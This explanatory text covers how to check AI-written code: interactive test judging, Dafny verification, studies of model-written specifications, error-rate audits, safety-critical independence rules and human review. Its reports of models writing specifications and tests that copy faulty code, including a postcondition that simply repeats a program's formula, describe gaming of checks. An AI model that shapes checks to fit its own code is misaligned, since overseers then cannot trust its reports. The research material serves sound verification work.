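If no earlier program exists, a person who knows what the program is for can supply the verdict. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* introduced TiCoder, a system that needs very little of that person's time. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder runs every program on every test. It then shows the user one test. The user says whether the test's expected result is right by answering yes, no or "undefined", which means the program need not handle that input. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer and can then show the user another test.

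To learn as much as possible from each answer, TiCoder prefers tests that split the remaining programs evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

score = min(p, f) ÷ max(p, f)

Suppose again that six of ten programs use `>` and four use `>=`. A test of a cancellation 48 hours ahead scores 0 because every program passes it. A test that expects a fee of 20 at exactly 24 hours scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, so TiCoder shows it first. When the user rejects it, TiCoder discards all six wrong programs, even though they were the majority.

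Like other methods that look for disagreement, TiCoder may never raise the question if all ten programs use `>`. A team could guard against this by always showing an example at each limit in the specification.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried the method with 15 programmers from industry and universities. Each programmer had to find the correct program among up to five candidates, or decide that none was correct. They saw only the programs for one task, first judged two generated tests for another, and first supplied the expected outputs for two inputs for a third.

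| | Programs only | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for judging tests. The differences in time could be due to chance, but both forms of the method clearly reduced the workload.

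People also made mistakes, especially when they had to produce the answer. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that users might not have noticed the error if the test had given 3 as the result. A person who approves a plausible but wrong result passes on the model's misreading, and TiCoder then discards every correct program.

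The researchers also simulated the method on a larger scale, with a reference program answering in place of the user. On HumanEval, the success rate of code-davinci-002 rose from 30.5% to 51.7% after one judged test and to 74.4% after five. The rate reached 84.5% when the simulated user also supplied correct outputs for rejected tests. With real people, judging tests had worked better than supplying outputs. The simulation probably reversed this result because the simulated user never makes a mistake.

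Running programs on a confirmed example can be more effective than showing the example to the model. One version of GPT-4 solved 70.4% of HumanEval's problems with all the tests in its prompt. It solved 76.1% when it wrote programs without seeing the tests and TiCoder selected one after a single test was judged. Trusted examples that come with a problem can also be used to filter programs, without anyone having to judge a test, as Cho and colleagues did before grouping programs.

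### Formal verification

Tests check a finite number of inputs, while formal verification proves that code meets a *formal specification* for every allowed input. The specification's *precondition* defines which inputs are allowed, and its *postcondition* defines what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier attempts the proof. A model may write the code, the specification and any hints the proof needs, but the model's assessment doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

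Here is the cancellation rule in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, with the remaining time in minutes:

```dafny
method CancellationFee(remaining: int, fee: int)
    returns (charge: int)
  requires fee >= 0
  ensures remaining > 24 * 60 ==> charge == 0
  ensures remaining <= 24 * 60 ==> charge == fee
{
  if remaining > 24 * 60 { charge := 0; }
  else { charge := fee; }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. `==>` means "implies". The code does exactly what these lines state, so the verifier proves it correct for every possible number of minutes. It therefore also proves that a customer who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead pays the fee, contrary to the booking terms. If the first `ensures` line used `>=` and the second used `<`, the same code would fail verification.

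A formal specification can also be too weak. Without the second `ensures` line, this one places no condition on late cancellations. The verifier would then accept the faulty code, the correct code and a version that never charges anybody.

The proof does not cover every fault. The method receives the remaining time as a number, so the proof still holds even if that number was calculated incorrectly, as it was for the Paris booking.

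#### How often model-written specifications are wrong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write formal specifications for 581 programming contest problems. The agents could run a verifier on sample cases and revise their work. The researchers then converted each specification into an ordinary program and ran it on hidden cases. The program had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Some cases came from contestants who had searched for inputs that would break other people's solutions, and these cases exposed errors that the official tests missed.

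Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every hidden case for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and openly available models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed even on problems they could solve in code. A finite set of cases can miss errors, so the share of correct specifications can only be lower than these rates, unless some of the cases are wrong.

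The paper illustrates the errors with the problem of finding the first position of a value in a sorted list. One specification requires only that the value be at the returned position. For the value 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts position 3 (counting from 0), although the first 20 is at position 1. Another specification is too strict. It requires each number to be larger than the one before it, so it rejects this valid list.

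A second experiment, in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured how often a wrong specification lets a wrong program pass verification. It used 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs, all originally written by human contestants. Three models wrote formal specifications, each from a problem description and one program, with no indication of whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that each program met its specification.

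| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs verified | 14.6% | 25.2% | 15.6% |
| Wrong programs verified | 9.2% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Wrong programs that received a faithful specification | 24.6% | 26.0% | 24.3% |

These figures imply that a successful proof multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.0 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 6.9 for GPT-5.5. One reason few wrong programs pass is that few programs pass at all. On programs with no branches or loops, where proofs are easiest, 60% of correct programs passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, but so did 40% of wrong ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 65% and 13%. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the models might do better in normal use.

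Of the 185 specifications that let a wrong program through, 111 followed the program's faulty behaviour and 74 were too weak to exclude it. The researchers sorted them with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. Still, the result resembles what happens when a model writes tests with faulty code in view.

Hiding the code is a less practical remedy here than for tests. A proof about a loop normally needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and a model can hardly write one for a loop it hasn't seen. When the models saw only the description and the function's name and arguments, the share of correct programs that passed verification fell from 18.5% to 9.3%. It was highest, at 22.7%, when they saw only the code. In one case, a program returned `2*n*(n-1)+1` and GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition. The verifier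 can prove such a specification immediately, whether or not the formula is correct.

Wang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the model works out the conditions from the description alone before it sees the code. It then revises the specification using the verifier's messages and a model judge. The share of correct programs verified rose to 24.3%, and the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29.5%.

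#### Testing the specification itself

One way to check a formal specification is to ask another model to read it. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the hidden cases caught.

*Clover*, by Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), checks more systematically that a program, its documentation and its formal annotations agree with one another. A verifier proves that the code meets the annotations. For the other comparisons, a language model regenerates one of the three from another. For example, it writes new code from the annotations alone, and *Clover* tests whether that code behaves like the original. This can reveal annotations that are too weak, because they lack the information needed to rebuild the program. On a set of textbook-level Dafny programs, *Clover* accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately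 incorrect ones.

Consistency does not rule out a shared misreading, though. A model that misreads the cancellation rule will write `>` in both the code and the annotations. It will write `>` again whenever it rebuilds either one from the documentation, so *Clover* finds no disagreement.

Concrete examples can reveal errors in a specification even when the model's code agrees with it. In a method that Lahiri describes, a specification must accept examples with correct outputs and reject the same examples after a tool has altered the outputs. The method exposed a flaw in a model-written Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repetitions. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the lists have elements in common.

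*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to 110 Dafny programs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several postconditions for the same method over repeated attempts. The verifier accepted the code with each of them, and only the tests showed which were wrong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) measures preconditions and postconditions separately, so that a model can revise whichever clause is too weak or too strict.

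One example can expose both faulty specifications of the cancellation rule. With 1,440 minutes remaining and a fee of 20, the correct charge is 0. The misread specification rejects this result, while the weak one accepts it but also accepts a charge of 20. However, if the model that misread the rule also wrote the example, it would expect 20, and the misread specification would pass. As Lahiri argues, only the user can say whether a specification is right, so someone who knows the booking terms has to confirm the example.

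## How far to rely on software that AI wrote and checked

Most changes to a program come without a proof of correctness, an older version to compare with, or an example that somebody has confirmed. The team often has only a report that all tests pass, and a model may have written every test. How well that report supports a claim about the program depends on the claim.

| Claim | What must be true of the tests | The cancellation function |
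|---|---|---|
| The program runs | The tests really ran the new code | Supported for the inputs tried |
| It still does what it did yesterday | The tests are older than the change, and nobody altered them | The tests can support this from tomorrow, for the same inputs |
| It does what the business asked | The expected results follow from a correct reading of the specification | Not supported, because the boundary test expects the wrong fee |

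Even the first claim depends on the software that runs the tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of early repair tools in which some setups checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output. In the PHP setup, the repaired interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the result of each test, so that a skipped test does not count as a pass.

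Wu and colleagues also propose recording who wrote the tests and when, which behaviour the tests cover, where the expected results came from, what actually ran, and who decided that the change was correct. For the cancellation function, the record would show that one model wrote the code and the tests from the same sentence, and that nobody compared the results with the booking terms. A single label such as "independently validated" would hide this. They have not yet tested whether such records help reviewers.

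### Measuring the error rate on one's own project

Published error rates depend on the tasks and models in each study, but a team can measure its own. The most useful figure is the share of passing changes that are wrong. It already includes any overlap between errors in the code and errors in the tests, so the team doesn't have to assume that they are independent. An audit could work like this:

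1. Draw a random sample of changes that passed their model-written tests.
2. Give each change to a person who has seen neither the code nor the tests. This person gets the specification and a way to run the program.
3. The person writes down inputs and expected results before running anything, including a case at every limit in the specification.
4. If the program disagrees, someone who knows what the change is for decides whether the program is wrong, the auditor is wrong or the specification is unclear.

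For the cancellation rule, an auditor who hasn't seen the tests would write down a fee of zero at exactly 24 hours, but the program would return 20. Hiding the tests matters because an auditor who first sees their expected fee of 20 may accept it.

Suppose the audit finds 12 wrong changes in a sample of 200, or 6%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives the uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

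With p = 0.06, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If another five of the 200 changes are unclear, the team should report a range of 6% to 8.5% before adding sampling uncertainty.

If a team checks 200 passing changes and finds none wrong, the true rate of wrong changes could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so the team would need to check about 3,000 changes and find no errors to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

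These intervals account only for sampling error, but auditors also miss faults. If they find two-thirds of the wrong changes, the 12 they found imply that about 18 were wrong, or 9%. If they find only half, the true rate could be as high as about 3% even when they find no faults in a sample of 200. The team can estimate how many faults the auditors miss by mixing in some changes that it already knows to be wrong.

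The 6% is the share of passing changes that are wrong, not the share of wrong changes that pass. To estimate the second share, the team also has to audit changes that fail their tests. Suppose 900 of 1,000 first drafts pass and 100 fail. If 6% of the passing drafts are wrong, the tests missed 54 wrong drafts. If 60 of the failing drafts are also wrong and the other 40 are false alarms, the tests missed 54 of 114 wrong drafts, or 47%. The team has to use first drafts because agents usually repair failing code before they submit it.

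#### Different tasks and new models

One average can hide large differences between kinds of task. The 12 errors might consist of 3 in 150 routine changes and 9 in 50 changes that involve dates or money. The error rates would then be 2% (interval 0.7% to 5.7%) and 18% (9.8% to 30.8%). If dates and money later make up half of the work, the overall rate rises to 10% even if the model gets no worse at either kind of task.

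A new model version also makes an old audit unreliable, since even two versions of Claude Opus differed widely in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests. Small audits can't reliably detect a change in the error rate in passing work. If one sample of 200 contains 12 errors and the next contains 6, the difference could easily be due to chance. A team would need to audit about 750 passing code changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%.

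### Why coverage and mutation scores are not a substitute

An audit takes people's time, so teams often rely on figures a tool can calculate, such as coverage. But coverage does not depend on the expected results, so changing the expected fee in the boundary test from 20 to 0 leaves coverage at 100%.

A *mutation score* is the share of small planted faults that make at least one test fail. It is calculated as if the current code were correct, so it is a less strict measure than it looks. Suppose a mutation tool changes the faulty `>` in the cancellation function to `>=`. This corrects the program, but it makes the wrong boundary test fail, so the tool counts a fault as caught. The right boundary test already fails on the original code, so the team would have to remove it to calculate a score.

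In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared coverage and mutation scores with the detection of real bugs. They took 318 faulty methods from 17 Java projects, along with a corrected version of each method. Eleven models, some in two modes, wrote about 101,000 tests from either the faulty or the corrected code.

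When the models worked from corrected code, branch coverage and mutation score both helped to compare models. Across the 13 combinations of model and mode, each had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection. Among suites by a single model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. A team that uses one model therefore learns little about bug detection from seeing that one change has higher coverage than another.

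When the models worked from faulty code, test coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, even across models. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for that case because doing so would exclude the tests that expose the bug. Some of the tests passed only if the code produced the faulty output, as in the earlier experiments where the models could see faulty code.

The number of tests is no better an indicator, since it was only weakly related to bug detection in the same study. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and others in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Prompting the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the outcomes.

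### What independence means in safety-critical work

Safety-critical software needs error rates so low that a sample of a few hundred changes cannot confirm them. The standards for such software therefore also regulate who checks it.

The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C. *AMC 20-115D*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, recognises it as one way to show compliance, but not the only one. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, summarises DO-178C's rules on independence. At the two most critical levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, someone other than the developer must carry out certain checks. Whoever wrote the code must not also write the tests that are based on detailed requirements. The stated purpose is to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the code and the tests.

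The rule lets the tester work for the same company and the same manager as the programmer, and lets a programmer write tests based on the high-level requirements. A tool can also replace the second person if it provides an equivalent check, and aviation has a separate process for "qualifying" tools used this way.

IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, is a common reference for a stricter form of independence. JDN's *Definition of IV&V*, from a Malaysian government agency, describes this form as checking by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA's *SWE-141* requires all three kinds of independence for human spaceflight, for projects costing over a billion dollars and for some smaller missions. The checkers must not have worked on the software. They choose what to examine and how, report to different managers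 and have their own budget. They also start early so they can form their own understanding of the system.

The table shows how these requirements apply to two common arrangements. The answers follow from the wording and purpose of the rules and are not rulings by any authority.

| Requirement | Fresh session of the same model | Model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| The tester has not worked on the code | Met only in the sense that the session has not seen it | Met |
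| A different person writes the tests | Not met, unless an authority accepts the model as an equivalent tool | Not met, with the same exception |
| One misinterpretation cannot affect both | Not met for misreadings that the model repeats | Depends on how often the two models share errors |
| Separate management and budget | Met only if a separate organisation runs the tests | Met only if a separate organisation runs the tests |

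A developer and an outside checker with different managers and budgets could still ask the same model what "up to 24 hours before" means and get the same wrong answer. They would meet the requirements for managerial and financial independence. Those rules separate people and institutions, which made sense when each person brought their own understanding of what the software should do.

Aviation has faced a related question about ordinary tools. In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon asks whether two separately developed tools can replace one qualified tool. DO-330, the tool qualification standard, mentions the idea but does not define how much credit it earns, so authorities may give different answers.

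#### Guidance on AI tools

Guidance written for language models is only starting to appear. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the paper proposes qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk. Whether a model that writes code needs qualification would therefore depend on whether the verification is independent. If the verification consists of another model's tests, people are relying on that model's output too.

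ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, is stricter. It notes that the output of AI tools is probabilistic, which does not fit a qualification process designed for predictable tools, and concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Other slides from the same workshop, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, list two standards in preparation. ISO 22440, a draft international standard, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard, was due at the end of 2026.

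Older rules for generated code do not transfer easily to code from language models. MISRA (2025), from a consortium that publishes guidelines for embedded software, covers tools that translate engineering diagrams into code and does not mention language models. Engineers can run these diagrams as simulations, so they can give the diagram and the generated code the same inputs and compare the results, as the car safety standard ISO 26262 requires. They cannot run a sentence in a prompt this way. According to Parasoft, a testing-tool vendor, MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, without the leniency it allows for conventional generators.

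### Whether human reviewers fill the gap

If people have to provide the independent check, it matters whether they still examine the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technical chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

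| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers had too many changes to read, but they did not review the AI-written ones less closely. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

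The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. They would probably miss the cancellation error too, because a customer who pays a plausible fee may never complain.

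Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects. The approval rate for agent-written changes rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

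Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got into the habit of approving changes, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also reduced their comments the most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so better code would produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, but the researchers could not measure its quality.

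Other evidence on effort is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference. The paper also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and people who did take part in reviews often steered the agent instead of examining its code.

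#### Reviewers who check the tests

A reviewer with little time might read only the tests. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues measured how well this could work. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions about the results, and asked whether each assertion was right. The programmers could assume that the function itself was correct.

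The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. At these rates, if one assertion in ten is wrong, about 7% of those a programmer approves are still wrong. Explanations written by a model did not help overall. Inaccurate explanations made the programmers more confident than no explanation did, and led to worse judgements than accurate ones.

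One wrong assertion was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion required 1, 1. The assertion looks plausible until someone tries a list with a repeated number. The assertions in the experiment came from older models and stated general rules, which are harder to read than one input with one expected result. Still, the experiment supports having auditors write their own expected results before they see the model's.

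*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which people judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests, rather than whether it was correct. A reviewer who approves a change because its tests pass adds no independent check.

### Two views of cheap tests

Supporters of generated tests can argue that a test doesn't have to be independent to be useful. Generating one takes little effort, and it can catch faults before users find them. Many faults are also easy to trigger. In 59% of the faulty programs studied in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, at least a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault.

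*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody needs to read code that passes sufficiently rigorous tests. But it does not count unit tests written by the agent that wrote the code, and it requires tests that compare the outcome with a real-world state the agent cannot fake. It therefore supports relying on outside checks rather than on a model's own tests.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests stop being independent evidence when AI writes them along with the code. Users then have to check whether the tests express what they wanted, so they have no less work than before. Passing tests may also make people overconfident, since agents' results on their own tests are only weakly related to their results on hidden tests.

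Both views can be right, because the effect of tests that take little effort to write depends on what the team stops doing once it has them. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are wrong, the tests catch half of those, and a careful human review catches 60% of the wrong changes it examines.

| Checks | Wrong changes left |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Generated tests only | 5 |
| Human review only | 4 |
| Both | 2 |

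Adding tests to the review halves the remaining faults. Replacing the review with tests leaves more faults than before, even though the tests are useful and every accepted change passes them. It is unclear how often teams replace review with tests. *The Kitchen Loop* cites one survey in which 36% of practitioners who generate code with AI skipped quality checks and 10% left them to the same AI. It cites another in which 69% of professional developers carefully reviewed every change made by an agent.

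A team that cannot review every change can use its audit to decide which changes are worth reviewing. If a review costs €50 and finds 70% of wrong changes, it pays for itself when the average fault costs more than €50 ÷ (0.7 × share of passing changes that are wrong). At the audit's error rates, that threshold is about €3,600 for routine changes and €400 for changes involving dates or money. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.
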